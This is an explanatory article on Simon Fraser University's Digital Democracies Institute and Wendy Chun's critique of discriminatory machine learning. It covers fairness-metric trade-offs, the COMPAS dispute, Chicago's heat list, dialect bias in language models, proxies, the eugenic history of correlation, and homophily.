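# The Digital Democracies Institute on algorithmic fairness and machine learning discrimination

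## The institute and the fairness problem it addresses

The Digital Democracies Institute is a research institute at Simon Fraser University, in the Vancouver area of Canada. It brings together scholars from the humanities, the social sciences and data science to study how digital media affect democracy, and one of its stated aims is to combat "discriminatory algorithms". The media theorist Wendy Hui Kyong Chun founded the institute. Her book *Discriminating Data* (2021) is about machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns patterns from past examples and applies them to new cases. Chun argues that a model trained on a discriminatory past will discriminate, and that technical repairs to the model alone cannot correct this.

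### From research group to institute

Chun came to Simon Fraser from Brown University in 2018 and holds a Canada 150 Research Chair there, one of a set of posts Canada created to attract scholars from abroad. In *Uncovering the Humanities in Data Science*, a podcast interview from the Cogut Institute for the Humanities, she calls the institute "very much a post-2016 venture". It began in January 2019 as the Digital Democracies Group, funded by her chair.

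Simon Fraser University's *Establishment of the Digital Democracies Institute* (2020) contains Chun's application to turn the group into an institute. The senate's planning committee approved the application on 9 September 2020 and sent the senate a motion to establish the institute for a five-year term. Chun listed 23 researchers at the university, 21 researchers elsewhere and 19 partner organisations. The partners included a division of the chipmaker Intel and New York University's AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI.

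Three research streams were already running. Under "Beyond Verification", researchers study why misinformation spreads even when it has been fact-checked. "From Hate to Agonism" is about abusive language and how to turn hostile online exchanges into arguments between opponents who keep talking. "Desegregating Network Neighborhoods" is about homophily, the tendency of similar people to be connected. The Social Science Research Council's profile *Wendy Hui Kyong Chun*, written shortly before Chun's book came out, lists a fourth stream, which shares the book's main title and covers the place of race, gender, class and sexuality in big data. Chun led all four streams.

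By the time of the application, the group had raised $3.669 million. The larger sums Chun listed were $725,000 for infrastructure from the John R. Evans Leaders Fund, $545,000 from the Canada 150 chairs programme, $503,483 from a joint British and Canadian AI initiative, and $225,223 from Canada's research council for the social sciences and humanities. The Mellon Foundation, an American funder of the arts and humanities, later paid for the Data Fluencies Project, which Chun also leads. According to Urbanomic's *Wendy Hui Kyong Chun*, the project combines interpretive methods from the humanities and the arts with critical data science, and looks for new ways to engage with or resist a world full of data.

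The institute's first five-year term ended in 2025. Simon Fraser University's *Centres and Institutes Annual Reports* (2025), a committee package from that November, lists the institute under a motion for five-year renewals. The minutes that Simon Fraser University (2025) published for 1 December show that the senate received the renewal applications "for information". Neither document gives the committee's vote. But sending the applications to the senate for information suggests that the committee had approved them, because in 2023 it approved such renewals itself, under delegated authority, before reporting them to the senate in Simon Fraser University's *Centres and Institutes Renewal Applications* (2023). The institute therefore most likely has a second term, to 2030. Chun's first term as director was also for five years. She still held the post in September 2025, according to *Wendy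 Hui Kyong Chun* (2025), a profile from the Berlin arts centre HKW.

The institute was founded to develop AI as well as to combat discriminatory algorithms. Simon Fraser University's founding proposal promises "responsible AI systems" to turn hostile exchanges on social media into productive dialogue. One such system, already in development at the time, was to support counter-speech, which means replying to abuse instead of removing it. The institute undertook to release it as open source. The related grant application, for a three-year project on detecting and countering abusive language, lists the computer scientist Kalina Bontcheva of the University of Sheffield as the lead in Britain and Chun as her counterpart in Canada.

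Chun explains the thinking behind these tools in an interview with the Cogut Institute for the Humanities. Bontcheva's group had worked on rules that detect abuse from particular words in particular grammatical structures. Detectors of this kind handle context poorly, and regularly flag Black English and people who are talking about racism. Chun's answer was to have the software flag language without deciding anything, and to give the tool to users rather than platforms. Someone who received a phrase could then see how often people had used it and how others had responded. Abuse detectors produce false positives, as other classifiers do, so the institute's own tools raise a version of the problem it studies elsewhere.

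The institute's position on discrimination in machine learning is mostly Chun's. Its founding proposal says little on the subject beyond a commitment to combat discriminatory algorithms and a statement that machine learning has amplified inequalities in hiring, policing and education. The theory of why that happens comes from Chun's own books and articles. Nothing in the proposal commits the other researchers it lists, who range from political theorists to computer scientists, to that theory.

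### How a classifier is trained and checked

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, such as abusive or harmless, creditworthy or not. To build one that predicts whether a person released from custody will commit another offence, developers start from records of past defendants. Each record holds some features, such as age and number of earlier arrests, and an answer, which is whether that person reoffended within two years. These records are the training data. The answers are called the ground truth, although they are only what someone recorded and may be inaccurate.

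Training a simple model means finding a weight for each feature. The model converts the weighted sum of a defendant's features into a score between 0 and 1. The weights start out arbitrary. The program scores the past defendants, compares the scores with the recorded answers, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the total error, and repeats this until the error stops shrinking. The weight on earlier arrests grows if people with many arrests turn up more often among the recorded reoffenders, so nobody has to specify in advance that arrests matter.

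A model can do well on cases it has already seen by memorising them, so developers hold some records back from training and validate the model by checking its predictions against the answers in those records. The held-back records usually come from the same archive as the training data, which is why Chun objects that validation rewards a model for repeating the past.

Somebody then has to choose a cut-off to turn the model's score into the decision a court needs. Everyone who scores above the cut-off is flagged. Both flagged and unflagged people may or may not reoffend, so there are four possible outcomes to count.

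A fairness measure is a numerical test of whether a model treats groups alike. The common ones are ratios of those four counts, which the tester works out separately for each group:

- The **false positive rate** is the share of people who did not reoffend whom the model flagged anyway.
- The **predictive value** of a flag is the share of flagged people who did reoffend.

The tester counts the same false alarms in both cases, but divides them by everyone who stayed out of trouble in the first and by everyone with a flag in the second.

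### Why the measures conflict

Suppose the model scores two groups of 100 people each. In group A, 50 people reoffend, and the model flags 30 of them plus 20 people who don't. In group B, 20 people reoffend, and it flags 12 of them plus 8 who don't. Flags are right 60% of the time in both groups (30 of 50 in A and 12 of 20 in B), so a judge reading a flag has no reason to treat the groups differently. The model also catches 60% of the reoffenders in each group.

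However, among people who do not reoffend, the model is four times as likely to flag those in group A as those in group B. Group A has 50 such people, and the model flags 20 of them, a false positive rate of 40%. Group B has 80, and the model flags 8, a rate of 10%.

This takes no bad faith and no sloppy programming. It comes from the base rate, the share of each group that reoffends, which is 50% in A and 20% in B. Call the base rate *p*, the predictive value *v*, and the share of reoffenders that the model catches *c*. Among *N* people the model makes *c* × *p* × *N* correct flags. If a share *v* of all flags is right, then every correct flag comes with (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong ones. Divide the wrong flags by the (1 − *p*) × *N* people who do not reoffend, and *N* cancels out:

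false positive rate = *c* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

When *c* and *v* are both 0.6, the first two factors multiply to 0.4. The last factor is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B, so the results are again 40% and 10%.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). If two groups differ in *p*, then *v*, *c* and the false positive rate cannot all match across them, unless the model never raises a false alarm or never catches anybody. No risk score in use meets either exception. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had reached a closely related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), which applies to the scores themselves, before anyone picks a cut-off. They asked that a given score mean the same risk in every group, that reoffenders have the same average score in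 every group, and that non-reoffenders do too. All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

The remaining choice is which measure to leave unequal. If the model lowered group A's false positive rate to 10% while keeping 60% of its flags correct, it would produce 5 false alarms and only 7 or 8 correct flags, missing about 85% of group A's reoffenders. Raising group B's false positive rate to 40% instead would produce 32 false alarms alongside the 12 correct flags, so 27% of group B's flags would be correct. A more accurate model narrows all these gaps but, outside the exceptions, does not close them.

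### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 this arithmetic figured in a public dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that the American company Northpointe sold to courts and corrections departments. COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10 using a questionnaire and their criminal record, but not their race. Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. For *Machine Bias* (2016), they checked who had a new offence on record within two years, and counted any score of 5 or above as a flag.

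| ProPublica's two-year data | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Reoffenders the score missed | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Flags that proved right (predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

Angwin and her colleagues concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged. Northpointe's researchers William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan replied in *COMPAS Risk Scales* (2016) that flags were right about equally often for both groups, and if anything slightly more often for Black defendants. Both sides' figures were correct. Because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, no score of that accuracy could have had equal predictive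 values, equal false positive rates and equal miss rates all at once.

The base rates explain only part of the gap. If COMPAS had flagged the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and its flags had been equally reliable, the formula would give Black defendants a false positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants. The actual ratio in Broward County was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones. A single cut-off can produce this difference by itself, because when one group's scores are higher, it flags a larger share of both the reoffenders and the non-reoffenders in that group.

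Which measure should have priority depends on the consequences of each kind of error, which the formula does not measure. A judge deciding how far to trust a score will look at predictive value, while a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble but is jailed because of a flag has more reason to care about the false positive rate.

In the Cogut Institute for the Humanities interview, Chun counts COMPAS among the programs launched under the Obama administration to counter racism, in the belief that software could not be racist if it didn't use race as a factor. She calls this "hopeful ignorance". Her dating is wrong, since Northpointe developed COMPAS in 1998, but she is right about inputs, because leaving race out of the questionnaire did not make the error rates equal.

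Both camps in 2016 also took the recorded outcomes as given. A defendant counted as a reoffender when the records showed a new arrest and charge, so offences the police never discovered were not counted. The 51% and 39% figures therefore measure policing as well as conduct.

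## Learning from a discriminatory past

Chun's first argument starts from records like these. In *Discriminating Data* (2021) she makes it about programs that infer personality from people's online activity, and adds that checking a model this way is standard in machine learning. The last step, about what predictions do to the world, is already in "Queerying Homophily", her chapter in *Pattern Discrimination* (2018), by Apprich, Chun and colleagues. As a list of premises and conclusions, the argument is:

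1. Records of the past reflect discrimination.
2. Developers train a model to reproduce those records.
3. They validate the model against more of the same records.
4. A model can therefore count as correct because it discriminates.
5. People act on its predictions, which helps to make them true.

The three lines above are enough to support the conclusion that a discriminatory model can pass as correct. The claim about acting on predictions needs separate evidence.

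### Two districts with the same crime

Two hypothetical districts, Hillside and Riverside, each have 1,000 residents, 100 of whom commit one offence a year, so the true rate in both is 10%. Police record 60 of the offences in Hillside, which they patrol heavily, and 20 in Riverside. A model trained on these records predicts rates of 6% and 2%. The rates in the records held back for testing are also 6% and 2%, so validation finds no error. Yet the model underestimates crime in both districts and rates Hillside as three times as dangerous as Riverside, although their true rates are the same.

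Now suppose a rival model correctly predicts 10% for both. Its measured error in validation is still 4 percentage points in Hillside and 8 in Riverside, so a developer who chooses between the two models on their validation scores will reject the accurate one.

More police records would not reveal the true crime rates. The recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of offences that police record, which gives 10% × 0.6 = 6% in Hillside and 10% × 0.2 = 2% in Riverside. The archive contains only the product, so a recorded rate of 6% could equally come from a district with a true rate of 6% where police record every offence. Separating the two factors requires outside information, such as a survey asking residents whether they have been victims of crime. Fairness measures calculated from police records have the same limitation. A tester who checks whether the predicted rate matches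 the recorded rate in each district will find a perfect match in both.

Uneven recording causes the problem. If police missed 40% of offences in both districts, the model would underestimate crime in each but still rank the districts correctly.

Sometimes the recorded answer is itself a human decision, and then the argument doesn't depend on hidden offences. In *Reimagining Networks*, an interview in The New Inquiry, Chun gives the example of a hiring program that Amazon trained on its own past hiring decisions. The program marked down applicants whose CVs contained the word "women". If Amazon's recruiters had favoured men, a model that favoured men would match their decisions better than one that did not.

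### How predictions shape the next records

Suppose the police have eight patrols, and each records 10 offences a year wherever it goes. Six patrols in Hillside and two in Riverside would produce the records above. If the department then divides its patrols in proportion to the model's predictions, it will again send six to Hillside and two to Riverside, and next year's records will again show 60 and 20 offences. The forecast will look perfect, and although the disparity won't have grown, nobody will find a reason to question it in the new records.

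A department does worse if it moves one patrol each year to the district with more recorded offences. The records go from 60 and 20 to 70 and 10 after one year, and to 80 and 0 after two. Riverside then appears to have no crime, although its residents still commit 100 offences a year.

Reports from the public counteract this feedback. If residents report 20 offences in each district regardless of policing, and each patrol finds 5 more, then six patrols in Hillside and two in Riverside produce records of 50 and 30 offences. Dividing the patrols in that proportion puts five in Hillside and three in Riverside, which produces records of 45 and 35 the next year. The gap continues to halve each year. The feedback is therefore strongest for offences that police find by looking for them, such as drug possession, and much weaker for those that victims usually report, such as car theft.

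A performative prediction is one that changes the outcome it predicts because people act on it. In the patrol example, only the recorded outcome changes, since the offending stays the same, but in lending the real outcome can change too. Chun told The New Inquiry that a lender who refuses someone credit, or charges them more for it, affects that person's future, and that such predictions are correct because "they program the future". A higher interest rate does make a loan harder to repay. But if the lender refuses the loan, the applicant never gets the chance to repay it, so the lender never finds out whether the prediction was wrong.

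### Chicago's heat list

In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department gave its district commanders a list of 426 people it considered at high risk of gun violence. The list was officially called the Strategic Subjects List but became known as the "heat list". Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated this pilot for the research organisation RAND in *Predictions put into practice*, and Chun relies on their results.

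The first version of the model estimated a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim from two numbers drawn from arrest records. The first was the number of homicide victims who had been arrested with that person. The second was the number who had been arrested with one of that person's co-arrestees. Staff at headquarters then reviewed the scores and chose whom to list. Commanders received almost no guidance on how to use the list, and most told their officers to contact the people on it.

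The department refused to assign people to the list at random, so Saunders and her colleagues had to build a comparison group. They started with 17,754 people who had arrest records and at least one link to a homicide victim but were not on the list. Some had risk scores as high as those of listed people, partly because each district got its own top 20 and partly because headquarters used its discretion. The researchers weighted this group to resemble the listed people in age, arrest history and other respects, which left the statistical equivalent of 273 people. Listed people still had somewhat higher risk scores, so the researchers adjusted for that too.

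Over the following year, listed people were 2.88 times as likely as their matched counterparts to be arrested for a shooting. That figure is based on 9 arrests among the listed people and 5 in the matched group. The study's standard error implies a range from about 1.2 to 6.7, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size. The difference in shooting arrests was the only significant result among the five outcomes the researchers tested.

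The researchers found no effect on homicides. Three of the 426 listed people died by homicide, a rate not statistically different from the matched group's. Homicides across the city fell after the list came out, but they had already been falling, and the researchers found similar drops when they pretended the list had started in earlier months.

Listed people had more contact with the police, but this did not account for the rise in shooting arrests. The department's explanation was that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. If so, the prediction changed who was arrested without necessarily changing who fired a gun, much as patrols change the records in Hillside. But the arrests were not necessarily wrongful. Saunders and her colleagues thought the list might have "improved justice" by helping police find people who had committed shootings.

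Chun reports the 2.88 figure correctly in "Queerying Homophily" but omits the counts behind it. She then says that the list "possibly led to more homicides", because people whom the police contacted feared their neighbours would take them for "snitches". Her source, Jeremy Gorner's *Chicago Tribune* story *Chicago Police Using 'Heat List' to Prevent Violence* (2013), describes one man with that fear, Robert McDaniel, whom a police commander had visited at home in the Austin area. Gorner doesn't attribute any killings to the list. He reports that a listed man, Jacobi Herring, was shot dead that August, but Herring lived in South Chicago and police had so far visited people only in Austin, so a visit can't have marked him as an informant.

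The RAND study doesn't settle the matter. Saunders and her colleagues considered it unlikely that the list had provoked violence but could not rule it out. Because there were so few deaths, their estimate is compatible with listed people having anywhere from about a quarter of the matched group's risk of being murdered to nearly four times that risk. Later events give Chun's mechanism some support. According to Techdirt's *How Predictive Policing Got A Chicago Man Shot Twice*, which summarises an investigation by Matt Stroud for The Verge, people in McDaniel's neighbourhood came to believe that he was a police informant, and gunmen shot him on two occasions, both of which he survived. His case makes it plausible that being listed put people in danger, but it is only one case and not a homicide.

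The later history of the list shows how feedback can also affect validation. The target changed from homicide victims to anyone who became a "party to violence", meaning a victim or offender in a shooting. The model's developers reported that 29% of the top 400 people on a newer version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. If arrests counted as involvement and officers used the list to find suspects, the list may have led to some of the arrests that were counted as correct predictions. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that neither the department nor RAND had evaluated versions 2 to 5. The department ended the programme in November 2019.

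### Better records and self-defeating predictions

Chun writes in *Discriminating Data* that existing archives can never serve as ground truth because they are limited and biased. "Never" is too strong, because police seldom overlook a dead body, even though they may overlook far more drug use in one district than in another. The first version of the heat list tried to predict homicide victims, so its developers could check it against an outcome that hardly depends on where officers patrol.

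The inputs, however, came from arrest records, so two friends whom the police never arrest together have no link in the data, no matter how dangerous their lives are. Of the 405 people killed in Chicago during the study year, 338 had no recorded link to an earlier homicide victim, so a model built on such links could not have identified them. Validating the model against homicides would at least expose this failure, which validating it against arrests might hide.

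Developers can also replace a bad record with a better one. The Chicago Office of Inspector General objected that later versions of the model counted arrests as though everyone arrested were guilty, including people who were never charged or were acquitted. Separating arrests from convictions would have lowered or eliminated some people's scores. The office also objected to who was in the data, because anyone arrested even once in the previous four years got a score, even if the offense was no worse than speeding, while a gunshot victim with no arrests got none.

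These repairs have limits. A conviction normally begins with an arrest, so counting convictions would remove many false accusations but would not add offences in Riverside that police never noticed. Amazon could have trained its program on employees' later performance instead of its hiring decisions, but managers' ratings can be prejudiced too, and the company has no ratings for the applicants it turned away. How much a better label helps depends on how people produced it, which developers have to find out case by case.

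Chun grants in "Queerying Homophily" that predictions can be "self-canceling" as well as self-fulfilling. Her example is climate models, since people can act to prevent the future that a model projects. The same can happen in policing. In a field experiment, Mohler et al. (2015) compared patrols that followed a forecasting algorithm with patrols that followed the predictions of human crime analysts. The algorithm's forecasts led to an average 7.4% reduction in crime, while the analysts' predictions had no significant effect. Developers of the software helped write the study, so its results call for some caution. Still, the reduction is the opposite of the Hillside example, where more patrols lead to more recorded offences. If patrols deter crime, a forecast that was correct when it was made will look too high afterwards.

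A lower crime rate doesn't show that police treated people fairly. The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias* (2020) describes a related field test in which Brantingham, Mohler and Valasik examined arrests. Members of minorities made up about the same share of arrests whether software or analysts had chosen the places to patrol, but police made more arrests in the places the software chose. The researchers acknowledged that their results could not show whether the arrests themselves were biased. If analysts and software start from the same police records, Chun's argument would predict similar shares.

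### Language models

A large language model begins by learning to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, most of it from the web. Developers test its predictions on text they held back from training. If people write about some group with contempt, a model that gives contemptuous wording about that group a higher probability will predict the held-back text better. Chun's argument applies almost unchanged at this stage, with writing in place of police records.

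Developers then train the model further on human judgments. People rate or compare its answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers adjust the language model until its answers score well. Raters can penalise a racist answer even if the web is full of similar sentences, so in principle this stage can undo what the model learned from past writing.

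In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues published a study in *Nature* that tested whether language models judge speakers by their dialect. They adapted a sociolinguistics experiment in which listeners judge a speaker who says the same thing in two dialects. They gave language models pairs of statements with the same meaning, one in standard American English and one in African American English, and measured the probability the models assigned to various adjectives as descriptions of the speaker. Abdullah and Orji (2026) summarise the results in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*. Most of the models linked African American English with adjectives more negative than any stereotype of African Americans that researchers had recorded among people since the 1930s. When the prompt named the speaker's race, the associations were more favourable. Larger models were no better, and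 training on human feedback widened the gap between the models' overt associations with race and their associations with dialect.

One reason may be that the human judgments are themselves biased. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models often scored text in African American English lower than other text, and were on average 4% less accurate on it. If the judgments are biased, this stage is open to the same objection as the first, because it also learns from a discriminatory record, in this case the raters' preferences.

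Hofmann's team tested models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Abdullah and Orji ran a similar experiment on ten newer models whose weights anyone can download. They used 260 sentences in four varieties of English to measure how strongly each model associated the speaker with words relevant to housing, such as "reliable" or "messy". All ten models linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative words than standard American English, and the associations for Pidgin were generally the most negative. The models rated speakers of standard Nigerian English above speakers of American English as prospective tenants, but below them as the relationship became more personal, first as neighbours and then as roommates. Race alone can't explain that result, because both Nigerian varieties point to the same nationality, so social prestige seems to matter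 as well.

This evidence has two weaknesses. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions of the sentences, although two native speakers checked them. And the researchers measured word probabilities, so their results may not carry over to decisions about actual tenants.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to decision-making by having models score tweets. Three models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4, rated the tweets in 2,019 pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and aggression. All three had been further trained to be helpful and harmless. Tweets in African American English got worse ratings, and the gap grew when a model was given both versions of a tweet side by side, as it might be given job applicants to rank. The increase was less consistent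 in other versions of LLaMA.

Naming the dialect in the prompt made the bias even worse, whereas Hofmann's team had found milder views when the prompt mentioned race. The two results do not strictly conflict, since a dialect label is not a racial one, but they undermine the idea that further training reliably teaches models to hide prejudice whenever the subject is explicit. All three models date from 2024, and Abdullah and Orji tested only open-weight ones, so neither study shows how the leading commercial models of late 2026 behave.

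Kondapally and her colleagues also tried changing the ground truth. They trained LLaMA-3.1-8B to give the African American English versions of tweets the same scores it had given the standard English ones. This gave the model fairer examples than its original training data contained, and it reduced the bias on several traits, including intelligence, politeness and articulation, when the model rated tweets one at a time. When the model compared tweets side by side, which the new training had not covered, the improvement held for only some traits.

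## Correlation, proxies and homophily

COMPAS had no question about defendants' race, yet its false positive rates differed sharply by race. Chun's second argument is that this can happen because machine learning works by correlation, and in a segregated society many ordinary facts about people correlate with race. She also argues that the history of correlation matters because eugenicists developed it, and that online networks reproduce segregation by connecting similar people.

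### How an address stands in for race

Correlation measures how far two quantities vary together, without showing whether one causes the other. If each person has a value *x* and a value *y*, and the averages are x̄ and ȳ, the correlation coefficient is

*r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √[Σ(*x* − x̄)² × Σ(*y* − ȳ)²]

A person whose two values are both above average or both below average increases the numerator, and a person with one value above and one below decreases it. Dividing by the denominator keeps *r* between −1 and 1.

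Suppose a city has 100 people in group X and 100 in group Y, and that 80 people in X and 20 in Y live in the north, while the rest live in the south. Each person scores 1 for being in X or 0 for being in Y, and 1 for living in the north or 0 for living in the south. Both scores average 0.5, so everyone is 0.5 above or below average on each. The 160 people who are in X and live in the north, or are in Y and live in the south, each add 0.25 to the numerator of the correlation coefficient, *r*. The other 40 each subtract 0.25, so the numerator is 30. The denominator is 50, so *r* is 0.6.

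A lender now deletes race from its files and rejects everyone who lives in the north. It turns down 80% of X and 20% of Y without seeing anyone's race. The address is a proxy, a recorded feature that stands in for another.

Deleting the address as well would help only if nothing else in the files carried similar information. Suppose 80% of X and 20% of Y also use a certain supermarket, and that within each group, shopping there is unrelated to where people live. Then 64 members of X and 4 members of Y live in the north and shop there. A lender who guessed that such a customer belonged to X would be right 94% of the time, compared with 80% using the address alone. In her chapter in the volume by Apprich and colleagues, Chun cites a colleague's example of an innocuous category, "buys organic bird feed", that might reveal a lot about location, class and race.

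If the lender used to charge members of X more than their neighbours in Y, a model that leaves out race can't do that directly. But the difference between north and south remains.

### Why Chun rejects race-blindness

Chun writes in *Discriminating Data* that ignoring explicit markers of race "amplifies—rather than alleviates—racism". Past discrimination has affected where people live and what they earn, so a model trained on this information learns the effects of that discrimination. Because race was not an input, the results look like facts about individual behaviour. In "Queerying Homophily" she draws on the sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy, who argue that individualised scores make everyone seem to get what they deserve, which makes the scores harder to contest politically.

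The example supports the claim that ignoring race preserves discrimination better than the claim that it amplifies it. Suppose 12% of borrowers in the north default and 8% in the south, whichever group they belong to. The overall default rates are then 11.2% for X and 8.8% for Y, a gap of 2.4 percentage points. If a lender rejects applicants from any district with a default rate above 10%, the gap in rejection rates is 60 points. The cut-off causes that increase, and would do so even if the lender knew everyone's race. But a lender that ignores race can't calculate a fairness measure for each group, so it may never notice the gap.

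Chun doesn't think adding race to the data is enough either. She points out that face recognition that worked better on Black faces would not solve discriminatory policing. She considers proxies neither inherently harmless nor inherently harmful. Climate scientists, for example, need them to estimate temperatures that nobody recorded.

### Galton, Pearson and the astronomers

Chun traces correlation and linear regression to British eugenicists, who wanted to improve the population by influencing who had children. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, compared the heights of 928 adults with those of their parents. The children of unusually tall parents were also tall on average, but only about two-thirds as far above the norm as their parents. He called this regression. In 1888 he introduced correlation as a way to relate bodily measurements such as height and forearm length.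 His follower Karl Pearson published the formula above in 1896 and later became the first holder of a eugenics chair that Galton endowed.

Galton and Pearson both used statistics to further a eugenic plan. According to Chun, Galton wanted to maximise "good" deviations from the norm, and Pearson believed that selection could easily and continuously change future generations. Eugenicists treated whatever people learned during their lives as noise. Chun asks how a worldview in which intelligence could only be bred became the basis for machine learning.

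Her history is right about the study of heredity, but least squares, the usual method of fitting a regression line, is older. The French mathematician Adrien-Marie Legendre published it in 1805, in a book on the orbits of comets, and Carl Friedrich Gauss claimed to have used it since 1795. Astronomers had more observations than they needed to determine an orbit, all with small errors, so no single curve passed through every point. Least squares picks the curve that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the curve and the observations.

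For a straight line that predicts *y* from *x*, least squares gives a slope of

*b* = *r* × (spread of *y*) / (spread of *x*)

where the spreads are standard deviations. In the imaginary city the two spreads are equal, so the slope is 0.6. The line predicts 0.2 for members of Y and 0.8 for members of X, which are the shares who live in the north. The quantity that Pearson's formula measures was thus already implicit in Legendre's method, 17 years before Galton was born.

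Chun distinguishes Galton's version of regression from the modern one, which minimises the distance between the line and the data. Galton's real innovation was to study the scatter in his data, which consisted of differences between people that he wanted to breed for. An astronomer, by contrast, treats the scatter around a comet's orbit as error, because the comet has only one orbit.

### Whether the origin matters

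A method's origin does not determine whether it is valid. An opponent of eugenics using the same formula would also find a correlation of 0.6 in the city. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Who Shall and Shall Not Have a Place in the World?*, the standard response to this history treats the founders' politics as "external" to statistics and its methods as "internal". Historicist critics reject this distinction because they think the founders and their institutions shaped the methods.

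*The “Correlation” Between Statistics and Eugenics*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, presents one version of their case, that correlation is easy to mistake for causation "because it was made that way intentionally". If so, the history would help explain a common mistake, but researchers can avoid it by testing for causes, whatever Galton and Pearson intended.

Chun writes that correlation's eugenic history matters because correlation works by making the present and future coincide with a "highly curated past", not because the history predisposes every use of correlation towards eugenics. The eugenicists reconstructed a past that suited them and tried to design a future that would repeat it. She thinks data analysts do something similar when they select the records that a model learns from and must then reproduce in validation.

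This reply does not depend on the history of correlation. The lender's rule works only as long as future borrowers in the north resemble past ones, whoever invented the correlation coefficient. Relying on past data is also not always harmful. An astronomer uses past observations to predict a comet's return, but the prediction has no effect on the comet, whereas being refused a loan can change someone's life. The harm comes from selective records and from what people do with predictions, and Chun can show both without discussing Galton.

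The history is more useful when an old assumption was passed down with a method. Chun's example is the five-factor model of personality, which researchers used to infer people's traits from their online activity. She traces the model to eugenicists who used correlation and factor analysis to classify racial and gender groups by intelligence and other traits, and she quotes later proponents who still held that personality traits have only biological bases. Users of the model have reason to check that assumption, which they might not have known about without the history.

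### Correlation as evidence of discrimination

Correlation can also help people detect discrimination. Because the lender rejects everyone in the north and nobody else, the correlation between belonging to X and being refused a loan is also 0.6, and an auditor who found it would have good reason to investigate. Chun herself cites the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's finding that a name associated with Black people was 25% more likely to bring up an advert suggesting an arrest record.

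Auditors often need proxies themselves. Liu and Usunier (2023) point out in *Group fairness without demographics using social networks* that researchers have used names and addresses in place of race to look for disparities in areas such as hiring. In her interview with The New Inquiry, Chun suggests using biased models in a similar way. Amazon stopped using its hiring program, but she says it could be used to document the company's past discrimination.

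The auditor can't tell from a correlation what caused the disparity. The lender might have chosen the north to exclude X, or it might have looked only at default rates. Members of X might live there because earlier lenders refused them mortgages elsewhere. These explanations call for different remedies, and more than one can be true.

Chun therefore adopts a proposal by the sociologists Josh Cowls and Ralph Schroeder for "mixed methods", in which researchers explore data for correlations and then carry out causal research to explain them. This causal research can include hiring experiments, in which researchers send employers equivalent CVs under different, randomly assigned names, so a consistent difference in the replies must come from the names.

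Another reason not to stop at correlation is that it may be a coincidence. Chun cites Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo, who showed mathematically that very large datasets must contain spurious correlations because of their size. Her example of a correlation without an obvious cause is the "Super Bowl predictor", the idea that American share prices rise after a team from one football conference wins the championship and fall after a team from the other wins.

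### From a housing project to recommender systems

Chun also links eugenics to homophily, the principle that similar people connect with each other. She argues that data analysts take this principle for granted, whereas eugenicists hoped that similar people would reproduce with each other. The institute's research stream on "network neighborhoods" grew out of this concern.

The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton introduced the word "homophily" in a 1954 essay on friendship. Much of their evidence came from Addison Terrace, a public housing project in Pittsburgh with about 800 families, roughly half of them Black. Interviewers spoke to one member of almost every household and asked for the names of their three closest friends. They also asked whether Black and white people should live together in housing projects, and whether the two groups got along in this one.

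Lazarsfeld and Merton called residents "liberal" if they answered yes to both questions and "illiberal" if they answered no to both. "Ambivalent" residents opposed mixed housing but admitted it worked at Addison Terrace. Among white residents, 34% were liberal, 45% ambivalent and 21% illiberal. White liberals chose other liberals as close friends 43% more often than chance, and illiberals 53% less often. Illiberals chose one another 30% more often than chance.

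Kurgan, Brawley and colleagues (2019) went back to Merton's archive for *Homophily*, a project on which Chun collaborated. They found that Lazarsfeld and Merton had left out the Black residents, 88% of whom were liberal, because too few held other views for a comparison. Yet Lazarsfeld and Merton kept the figure for white illiberals, although, according to Chun in *The Space between Us*, it rested on fewer than 15 friendships and the researchers had discounted it in their own unpublished report. The exclusion had a statistical justification, since a group whose members nearly all agree provides little evidence of how disagreement affects friendship. But without the Black residents, the essay could not show whether shared values brought Black and white residents together.

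The essay did not present homophily as a law, and it called the question of whether birds of a feather flock together "egregiously misleading". One of its footnotes, quoted in *Living In/difference, or How to Imagine Ambi-valent Networks* (Albrecht, Chun and Kurgan, 2021), calls homophily a descriptive concept, not an interpretative one. In an unpublished 1949 manuscript, Merton, Patricia Salter West and Marie Jahoda had more bluntly called it "not a fixed tendency" and attributed it to social and cultural forces. Most of the friendships in the survey were between people with different views.

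As of June 2019, Kurgan and colleagues counted 1,777 academic papers on homophily. The number had risen steeply in the late 2000s, and computer science was among the leading fields. Chun connects this rise with recommender systems, many of which use collaborative filtering. These systems find users whose past ratings resemble yours and suggest things they liked. GroupLens, an early recommender for online news discussions, measured this similarity with Pearson's correlation coefficient.

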